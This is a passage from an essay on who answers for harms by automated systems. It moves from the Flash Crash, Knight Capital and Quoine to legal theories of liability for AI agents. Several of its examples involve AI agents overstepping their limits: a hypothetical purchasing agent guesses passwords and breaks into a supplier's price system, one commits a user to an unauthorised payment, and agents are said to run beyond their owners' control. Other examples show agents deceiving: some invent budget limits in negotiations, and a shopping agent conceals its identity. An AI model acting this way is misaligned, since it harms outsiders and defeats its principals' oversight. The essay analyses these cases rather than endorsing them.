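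No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The fund's program sold 9% of the volume, as instructed, and the fast traders' programs got rid of contracts that their owners did not want to keep.

### The man with the false orders

Almost five years later, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport. He had been spoofing, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would think supply or demand had changed. One of his programs placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the market price and kept moving them to avoid selling. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he ran this program for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, about five times a second, and sold only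 81 contracts. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and acknowledged making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that lasted for years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. A civil court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million and banned him from trading. The original charges carried up to 380 years in prison. He had spent four months in a London jail, and in 2020 a judge added only a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked her not to send him back to prison because he had helped them find other market cheats, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

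None of these penalties was for causing the crash. The civil court found that Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers. It noted the regulators' preliminary finding that this imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, the ready supply of people willing to trade, and that the loss of liquidity contributed to the crash. Because each of these three steps was only a contributing cause of the next, how much Sarao contributed to the crash is very uncertain.

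Aldrich and his colleagues, who include former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, think Sarao's spoofing probably contributed nothing to the Flash Crash. Fortune (2016) quotes their conclusion that it is "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash or that the crash was a foreseeable result of it. They blame the state of the market that day and a large order sold in a particularly disruptive way. The timing gives this view some support, since Sarao cancelled his program's orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time and the steepest fall began a minute later. But he had been pushing prices down for hours, and buyers who had left would not necessarily come back at once.

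Sarao also manipulated the price on at least 11 other days without causing a crash. By Himmelreich's test, he did not control the Flash Crash, because the same conduct in similar situations did not produce one. The mutual fund did not control it either. Nautilus observes that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

Sarao has a good argument that he did not cause the crash, but a weaker one that he could not have foreseen it. He placed false orders so that other people's programs would react and the price would fall. A sudden, much larger fall caused by other people's programs reacting is a harm of the same kind, so if he did help to cause it, its size would be a poor excuse.

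### No culprit, and new rules

The day after the staffs published their findings, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The mutual fund's sale was lawful, though its method looked careless. Daly criticised the fund for using a "fire-and-forget" program on such a large order, but thought anyone could have made the mistake. The fast traders had traded as they did on any other day. Nobody was convicted of causing the crash.

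This is partly the problem of many hands, but without the usual option of blaming the group. The ferry that sank in the English Channel belonged to a company, so one could at least argue that the company was responsible. The firms in the E-mini market were competitors who had agreed on nothing, and they did not form an organisation that could have a duty, break it or apologise.

It is less clear that the crash was a responsibility gap. Himmelreich's definition requires an act for which a human would have been responsible, and a crash is not really anyone's act. Human traders can also panic together and ruin one another without any of them deserving blame for the whole panic. Automation made the crash faster, and perhaps larger, but it did not obviously remove anyone who would otherwise have been to blame. The mutual fund's decision to ignore price is a better candidate for blame, and a human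 fund manager who told a broker to sell at any price would also have been responsible.

Regulators responded to the crash with new rules. On 20 May, two weeks after it, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010), told a Senate committee that the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, had already proposed measures against sudden price swings. These led to a trial of circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when a price moves too far too fast. The SEC also proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across markets. The regulators' staffs did not publish their final account of the causes until 30 September, when Schapiro said it reaffirmed the importance of steps the SEC had already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor (2010).

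Regulators can introduce a circuit breaker before they have explained a crash, because it works the same way whoever started the fall. But it doesn't help an investor who sold at a stub quote and wants to know who should answer for that. The SEC and CFTC staffs could tell him what happened, but only as outside observers.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

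| Date | What happened | Precaution that Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the live servers | A safeguard against someone switching it on by accident |
| 2005 | Engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete | A new test of Power Peg after the change |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed one | A second technician to check the work |
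| 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m. | A Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30 | Anyone whose job was to read them |
| 1 August, after the opening | The eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders that customers' requests no longer justified | An automatic comparison of orders coming in and going out |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, and Power Peg started there too | Instructions on when to disconnect from the market |

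The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on the server the technician had missed, the setting activated the old function, which no longer had a working counter. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

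When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The staff had the authority that Nyholm's "supervised agency" requires, but they did not know which machine to stop, and their attempt to take over made things worse.

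Responsibility is easy to assign in the Knight case because the fault involved no artificial intelligence and, according to the SEC's findings, the firm had been careless in about half a dozen ways. The SEC's legal basis for holding Knight responsible is more relevant to harder cases.

### A duty that comes before the harm

In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Under it, brokers and dealers who can send orders directly to exchanges must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of doing so. The controls must block orders that are obviously mistaken, duplicated or beyond the firm's preset financial limits. The firm must keep a written description of the controls and regularly review whether they work, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

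The SEC found that Knight had been breaking this rule since at least 14 July 2011, the day it first had to comply and more than a year before the accident. The breach was therefore the lack of adequate controls, which the $460 million loss made obvious. The SEC did not have to show that Knight should have foreseen that a function it had retired in 2003 would run again. Knight's lack of controls is close to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's idea of a control gap.

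Knight had already had a warning, though about a different system. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a test data check to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems might also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake before the attack on Hugging Face.

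Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC found that it had broken the rule "willfully", which in securities law means only that a person knows what he is doing, whether or not he knows that it breaks a rule.

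The SEC brought the case against the company alone. It did not name the technician who missed a server. That was a small mistake in a routine job compared with the $460 million loss. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

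So there was no gap in liability, and someone had to explain the failure and put it right. It is less clear whether there was a gap in blame. If a company can be a moral agent, Knight was plainly to blame. Otherwise, any blame has to fall on people, and the order describes many modest failings by people who each did part of a job. The market access rule avoids this difficulty by giving the duty to the firm.

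It also helped that Knight mostly harmed itself. Its orders moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some other investors paid more than they should have and others did better. But the penalty went to the US Treasury, and the SEC's order awarded nothing to anyone who traded at a bad price. A similar penalty would not compensate the supplier in the purchasing case.

### What the programmer had in mind

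When software makes a contract, people may not know about it until later. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made those offers, so the program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges. Offers gradually disappeared. Six days later, so few were left that Quoine's system classified two customers as unable to repay their loans of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

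By then, the best price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software inserted a fixed "deep price" when it found too few real offers to work from. The price was 10 bitcoin for 1 Ethereum, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 could not rely on a mistake it knew about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of the court reasoned that because the software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the knowledge that mattered was the programmer's. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They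 found that he had not. He had added the deep price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he would have needed to foresee "a perfect storm" to expect these trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. B2C2's own programmer had e-mailed the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", so the answer was obvious, and Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

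The dispute was about who was bound by a contract, not who was to blame. The majority's method also depends on the software being deterministic. B2C2's programmer chose the number 10, so a court can ask why, but asking what the purchasing agent's programmers had in mind would reveal nothing about the break-in. The trial judge had already suggested that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

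The majority would also consider what the person running the program learned between writing it and making the contract, and this part of its reasoning applies more easily to agents. If he discovered the mistake and left the program running to profit from it, his innocence at the start would not help him. By the same reasoning, a manager who read about her agent's failed passwords in March and did nothing, hoping for lower prices, could not rely on the harmless instruction she gave in January.

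### From trading programs to purchasing agents

Like Knight, the manager decided to connect software to other people's systems. A duty like the market access rule would require her to set limits on the agent before anything went wrong. Knight's $2 million limit shows why a limit must stop the machine by itself. If the purchasing agent's access had shut off automatically after three failed passwords, the dozen attempts in March would have ended early, and someone would have had to find out why.

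The market access rule works largely because trading is a narrow task. A broker can define a mistaken order by its price, its size or its similarity to the last one, and a simple check can reject it without knowing what the order is for. Some of a general agent's actions, such as payments and failed password attempts, are also easy to count, but no such check covers its conduct as a whole. A numerical limit can't identify a rude e-mail, or distinguish logging in to a supplier's website with an account the supplier provided from breaking in with a guessed password.

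Brokers must also be registered, so the SEC knows whom to inspect. Orders usually reach an exchange through a broker, which is therefore well placed to check them. By contrast, a forty-person firm needs no one's permission to run an agent on the web, and no intermediary checks what the agent does on a supplier's site. The firm's bank can refuse an unusual payment, but it can't see the agent log in to the site.

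The markets also kept unusually good records, so investigators could see who had traded with whom, second by second. Even so, they took almost five months to publish their findings, and Aldrich and his colleagues still disputed Sarao's part after studying the data by the millisecond. Knight's accident was easier to explain because one company held nearly all the evidence. An agent that breaks into a supplier's system leaves traces at the firm, the developer and the supplier, which may have no reason to share them. If the harm came from several companies' agents reacting to one another, investigators would face the same difficulties as in 2010, with much worse records.

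Financial losses are also easier to repair than many other harms. The Dow recovered most of its fall within twenty minutes, and Quoine could reverse its trades by changing a ledger, even though it had no right to. The supplier's $1 million could be repaid. But if the agent had copied the supplier's confidential prices and sent them to a rival, no payment or pause would undo the disclosure.

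## How courts and lawmakers attribute what AI agents do

If the supplier goes to court, it must sue a person or an organisation, not the purchasing agent, which the law treats as property. Roman lawyers had a similar problem with slaves, who were not legal persons but often traded on their masters' behalf. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the Roman solution. If a slave had acted on his master's orders, the master owed the whole debt. If the slave had traded with a fund that his master let him manage, the master owed only as much as the fund was worth. Modern courts can also hold someone liable for what an AI agent does without treating the agent as a person.

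### The agent as an employee

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can apply this rule, and related rules about people who act for others, to AI agents. The agent's conduct would then count as that of the person or company it acts for.

The rule applies only within what lawyers call the scope of employment. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while making a short detour to buy a sandwich, his employer probably has to pay, but not if the crash happens while he is taking the van to the seaside for the weekend, which the law calls a "frolic". According to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which Gervais and Nay quote, an employee is within the scope of employment while doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's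 control.

A human buyer who broke into the price system to save the firm 10% would probably be within the scope of his employment, because he was doing his job, however badly, and the firm stood to gain. The rule fits the purchasing agent even better, because it has no private errands and so could hardly ever be on a frolic in the ordinary sense. Gervais and Nay add that a broad instruction may widen the scope to every action that serves it. A manager therefore can't limit her responsibility by being vague, as she could if she were responsible only for what she authorised.

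An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a wrong, and an AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit one. Spadaro found the same problem in command responsibility. A court could instead ask whether the break-in would have been wrong if a human buyer had done it. Buchan and Tsagourias took a similar approach to commanders, and it is easier to accept in a civil case, where a mistaken ruling costs a firm money but sends nobody to prison. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more radical proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who would impose legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. An agent could then commit a wrong, and its user would have to pay for it.

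In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) instead compares using an AI agent to hiring a roofer. A householder tells the roofer what she wants and he decides how to do it, so she generally does not have to pay if he carelessly damages a neighbour's car. Yao thinks someone who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the method is in the same position.

Yao would have courts read the agent's log to see whether its steps led from the user's goal to the harm. If they did, the case resembles the roofer's, and liability falls mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent act without limits. If the agent had begun to pursue an aim that no one gave it, which Yao calls a frolic, the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The purchasing agent broke in to cut costs, so Yao would probably compare it to the roofer.

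Because the manager left the method open, Gervais and Nay would hold her firm more liable, while Yao would hold the employee who typed the instruction less liable. Both can be right about the purchasing agent, because the firm also decided what the agent could access and so is a deployer. They disagree about the woman whose phone agent opened forty accounts to buy concert tickets. Gervais and Nay's reasoning would make her pay because she delegated broadly, whereas Yao would mostly excuse her. Yao's comparison is weak here because the householder avoids liability partly because the neighbour can sue the roofer, and nobody can sue the phone agent. That leaves the company that made the agent, which may be the fairer defendant anyway.

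An employee normally has one employer, but an AI agent may serve two parties at once. A developer might set up a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with it, without the user knowing. Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them.

Different rules apply when an agent makes a promise than when it causes damage. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. American statutes already recognise contracts that software makes without a human watching. Gervais and Nay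 would ask whether the person who deployed the agent led the other side to reasonably believe that it could make such a deal. That test does not help the supplier, which never made a deal with the purchasing agent and did not know it was there.

### Carelessness and defective products

The supplier could instead argue that someone was careless. Under California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. The Indian Express reported in August 2026 that lawsuits over break-ins by AI agents would most likely depend on negligence, and that claimants would have to show a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm.

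In the purchasing example everyone took ordinary care, so a negligence claim fails. A real supplier would look for carelessness, and could start with the log that no one read for three months. The supplier would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Yao reports that some scholars would ask only whether agents' failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this test may establish a duty of care, but objects that it gives a court no way to divide the fault between a developer and a user who both had that duty.

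A claim for a defective product concerns the product's design rather than anyone's conduct. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a long time, however, they treated software as information, like the contents of a book, rather than as a product. Gervais and Nay think this is changing. Their main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the claimant alleged that a chatbot's design contributed to the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become emotionally dependent on it. The company called the chatbot a neutral tool for users' own expression, but a federal court in Florida let the case go forward, without yet deciding whether the product was defective. Gervais and Nay warn against reading too much into the ruling.

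An obvious alternative design for the purchasing agent would ask a person before logging in anywhere new. Yao proposes a general standard that would require an agent to describe any high-risk act and get approval before taking it. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Some coding agents already ask before running commands, but Yao notes that they react to technical risks. Such a system may treat a request to a supplier's website much like any other web request.

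Users may also turn the approvals off, as many of Anthropic's experienced users did. Yao thinks an informed choice to do so can increase the user's share of the fault, but does not excuse a developer whose agent can then harm outsiders without anyone's approval. A developer would also have to keep reliable logs, and a court could hold missing logs against it.

Even if the design was defective, the supplier might recover little. American courts have often refused to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases, and most of the supplier's $1 million may be lost trade. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, such as, possibly, a woman whose phone agent deleted her family photographs, so the supplier, as a company, has no claim.

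In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which courts would in some cases have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Gervais and Nay point out that the EU's AI Act largely avoids questions of liability, although its standards may influence what judges consider reasonable care. For now, the supplier would have to rely on the ordinary law of whichever member state it sued in.

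### A chatbot and a shopping assistant

The best-known early ruling came after Air Canada tried to avoid paying for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and asked for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

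In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

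The decision is narrow because Rivers based the airline's liability on fault. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. An airline that could show months of careful testing might have a better defence. A chatbot that answers customers on its owner's website also obviously speaks for the owner, whereas the purchasing agent did its damage on another company's system.

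The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, decided on 4 August 2026, concerns an agent on someone else's website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. On Amazon's site, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the browser's release that Perplexity's agents had no permission to use the site. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon until the case was over.

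Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant chooses its own steps on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity is the one accessing Amazon's computers.

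The appeal judges sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and in their view the user had accessed Amazon with its help. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the Act applies to such agents. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these facts, and they sent the case back to the lower court.

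Perplexity knew that Amazon objected. Identifying the Assistant as an agent would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to do so. Morally, this gives Amazon a fair complaint against the company as well as the shopper. But once the judges decided that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed the site, Perplexity's knowledge no longer mattered to the claim. In 2016 the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook demanded that it stop. In that case, the court simply assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers.

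### No blaming the machine

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in such lawsuits that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on chatbots that had "coaxed children into self-harm". The law applies to much more than chatbots, because its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems that work out from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Neither the purchasing agent's developer nor the firm could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

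The same section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Although defendants in California can no longer use Sparrow's argument that a machine's genuine choice might excuse the people behind it, they can still argue that no one could have foreseen the break-in. That defense fits Matthias's view that people are not responsible for what they could not predict.

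In practice, a lawyer can often recast "the agent did it on its own" as "no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to do it". The change still matters, because the developer then has to say what it knew, tested and considered, and the supplier can challenge each of those claims.

### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

Some legal scholars would use an AI agent's own behaviour as evidence of intent. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has never simply meant what is in someone's mind. Companies have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes that require intent. A person who signs a contract as a private joke may still have to honour it. Gervais and Nay therefore propose five factors for deciding when courts should treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people behind it.

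| Factor | Question | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did it go beyond its instructions? | A long way, since nobody had mentioned the price system |
| Goal persistence | Did it keep to its goal and change its methods when blocked? | Probably, since it had already tried a dozen passwords on another supplier's website |
| Inducement of reliance | Did its makers design it to win people's trust? | Hardly relevant, since the supplier was not relying on it |
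| Opacity | Can anyone explain why it acted as it did? | No one at the firm can |
| Deployment context | Is the setting risky, or are the people in it vulnerable? | Ordinary purchasing, with access to payments |

Gervais and Nay tested the first two factors. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a small web service while files went missing and settings broke. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits that their instructions had not mentioned. Gervais and Nay conclude that someone who deploys such agents cannot credibly call their scheming an accident. Their evidence is suggestive, but Claude Code designed and ran the experiments with little human guidance. Also, an agent's persistence in repairing a server does not show that it is likely to break into one.

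The factors point in different directions for the purchasing agent, and Gervais and Nay do not say how to weigh them. Opacity is also an odd sign of intent, since being unable to explain an act is no reason to think that anyone meant it. Opacity may be a good reason to make the company that built the machine produce its records or lose the case, which is closer to what Gervais and Nay want. But that is a rule about who must prove what, and calling the conduct intentional suggests that someone did something worse.

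Mukherjee and Chang propose a similar test called Operational Agency. They treat an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. They then graph everyone whose choices affected the result and use the graph to divide the fault. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction, meaning that a court looks through the machine to the people who shaped it.

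The safety features are the best guide to what people intended, because people chose them. If the agent could log in anywhere without asking, someone decided to build it that way and someone decided to leave it that way. The agent's goals are a less reliable guide, because the agent could enter the price system on purpose without its developer or the manager intending it to.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, looks for people's choices directly. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his proposal, which he published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He divides an AI system's life into five layers of human choice. For the purchasing agent, a court might ask:

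1. Objective: what did the developer reward the model for achieving?
2. Training and alignment: did its training discourage it from entering other people's systems?
3. Deployment: why did the firm give it a browser, email and payments together?
4. Instructions: should the employee have said more than "cut purchasing costs by 10%"?
5. Ongoing care: why did no one read the log between March and June?

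At each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. A company is not automatically liable because it made one of these decisions. He admits that the scheme will be hard to enforce when several companies contribute to one harm, the evidence is inside an opaque system, someone modifies the system later, or lawsuits take years. To help with evidence, he suggests that once a foreseeable harm has occurred, companies should have to show that they took adequate care. This resembles the presumption that the European Commission abandoned, except that the Commission's concerned causation rather than care.

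Hilbert's five layers are the most useful of these proposals for finding a careless decision, because they focus on choices that people made and can explain. But if the supplier's lawyers find only reasonable decisions in all five layers, they have no one to sue under his framework.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard would sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They draw on medieval English law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that this law distinguished safe dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, wild foxes and wolves.

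| | Someone is accountable | No one is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents, with no one overseeing them |

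Unlike a dog's breed, an agent's risk can change when its owner gives it new access. The purchasing agent would be like a Pomeranian if it could only read catalogues, and perhaps like a pit bull if it had access to payments and an open browser. The magazine describes the July attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI could still be held accountable even though it had lost control of its agents. An agent that no one currently controls can still have an owner to name as a defendant, unlike one that belongs to no one.

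Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. These would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. If no one can trace an agent to a human, he suggests holding the agent itself liable, much as the law treats a corporation. Gervais and Nay oppose making agents legal persons because an agent cannot feel shame or fear punishment, and any money it has would come from its developer or deployer. The people with real control might also hide behind the agent's legal status. Their objection is strong when an owner can be found, but weaker against Weinstock's suggestion, which covers only agents that no one can trace.

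### Crimes that nobody meant to commit

The hacking law that Amazon used is mainly a criminal statute, and it punishes only people who access a computer intentionally. No one behind the purchasing agent intentionally accessed the price system. The agent did, in whatever sense a machine can do anything intentionally, but the Ninth Circuit has said that a tool cannot be the "whoever" that the law punishes. A human buyer who did the same would be guilty. This looks like a responsibility gap as Himmelreich defines it, at least in criminal law.

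The Perplexity ruling may make it harder to find a guilty person. Perplexity's users wanted the Assistant to go to Amazon, so it was natural to say that they accessed the site. But if a court said that the employee had accessed the supplier's system, it would attribute the act to someone who did not intend it, and the developer could say that it had accessed nothing. The Indian Express cites several law firms' view that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program, rather than a person, breaks in. Anthropic's tests raise another problem, because Anthropic did intend its models to break into a company's systems but believed that the company was fictional.

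Some crimes require only recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal laws, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay would apply this test to the decision to deploy an agent, so a court would not need to find that anyone wanted the break-in. At the rate imagined earlier, one break-in per thousand agents a year, the manager might fairly say her risk was small, but a developer with 10,000 customers could not, because it should expect about ten a year. Whether the developer was reckless would then depend on whether that risk was justified.

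Prosecutors can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it. If the manager never opened the log because she was busy, she was at most negligent, but if she left it closed because she suspected what was in it, she could be treated as knowing its contents. Companies are easier to convict, because American courts sometimes add together what different employees knew. This could matter to a company like OpenAI, whose staff each saw part of the warning signs. But combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intention to break in if none of them had one.

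*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a more unsettling case, in which an agent hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Grace was guilty of poisoning her husband through her innocent son, but here the planner is a machine, and the people it hires may not know that they are taking part in a crime. The article also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 after he set out with a crossbow to kill the Queen. A chatbot had told him that his plan was "very wise". A human friend who said the same would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime, but the judge reached no conclusion about whether the chatbot was culpable. Chail was still responsible for what he did, so the responsibility gap in his case covers only the encouragement.

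*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, a separate crime of knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose agents cause public harm. The crime of bypassing safeguards is the easiest of these to defend because it punishes something a person chose to do. Strict criminal liability would guarantee that prosecutors had someone to convict, but Kiener's objection to officers who sign a blank check applies here too.

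Lawmakers can require someone who did nothing wrong to pay compensation, as with employers' liability, but they cannot make that person deserve punishment. If existing rules leave the supplier without a remedy, lawmakers can write one that makes the firm or the developer pay, even if neither did wrong.

Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law should be a last resort here, and that lawsuits and regulators' penalties will often be more suitable. They suggest making it a crime to endanger others by deploying an agent without adequate controls, which would avoid the problem of intent. Like Knight under the market access rule, a manager could then be guilty before her agent had done any damage. A manager who had set sensible limits and read the log every week would not be guilty, even if her agent got into the price system and cost the supplier $1 million.

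## Which of developer, deployer and user should pay

If lawmakers decide that the supplier should get its $1 million back even when no one did wrong, they still have to choose who pays. Economists who study accident law would put the loss on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost, regardless of blame, so that this party has a reason to avoid the next one.

### Coase and Calabresi

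The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1960 why it might not matter who is liable. The Coase theorem, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) describe it in a survey of accident law, holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whatever the legal rule. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent is certain to do $1 million of damage to a supplier unless the firm spends $100 on a precaution. If the firm is liable, it will spend the $100. If it is not, the supplier will pay the firm to take the precaution. The rule affects only which of them bears the $100 cost.

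In practice, a supplier cannot negotiate in advance with every firm whose agent might visit its website. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi considered such cases in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought that accident law should be just and should also keep down the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, insuring against them and running the courts. When several parties could each prevent an accident but cannot bargain with one another, he would put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the one who could prevent it at the lowest cost. This may be the person who did the harm, the victim or someone else.

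In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. A court that follows Hand has to estimate all three numbers. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed an easier test. The court would only decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party would bear the loss, whether or not it had been careless.

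The cheapest cost avoider can be someone nobody would blame. Suppose 500 of the supplier's customers use purchasing agents, and the supplier could keep all the agents out of its price system with a second login check that costs $3,000 a year. That is $6 per agent per year, probably less than any customer or developer would have to spend. On Calabresi's reasoning, the loss should then stay with the supplier, even though it is no more to blame for the break-in than a householder with an old lock is for a burglary.

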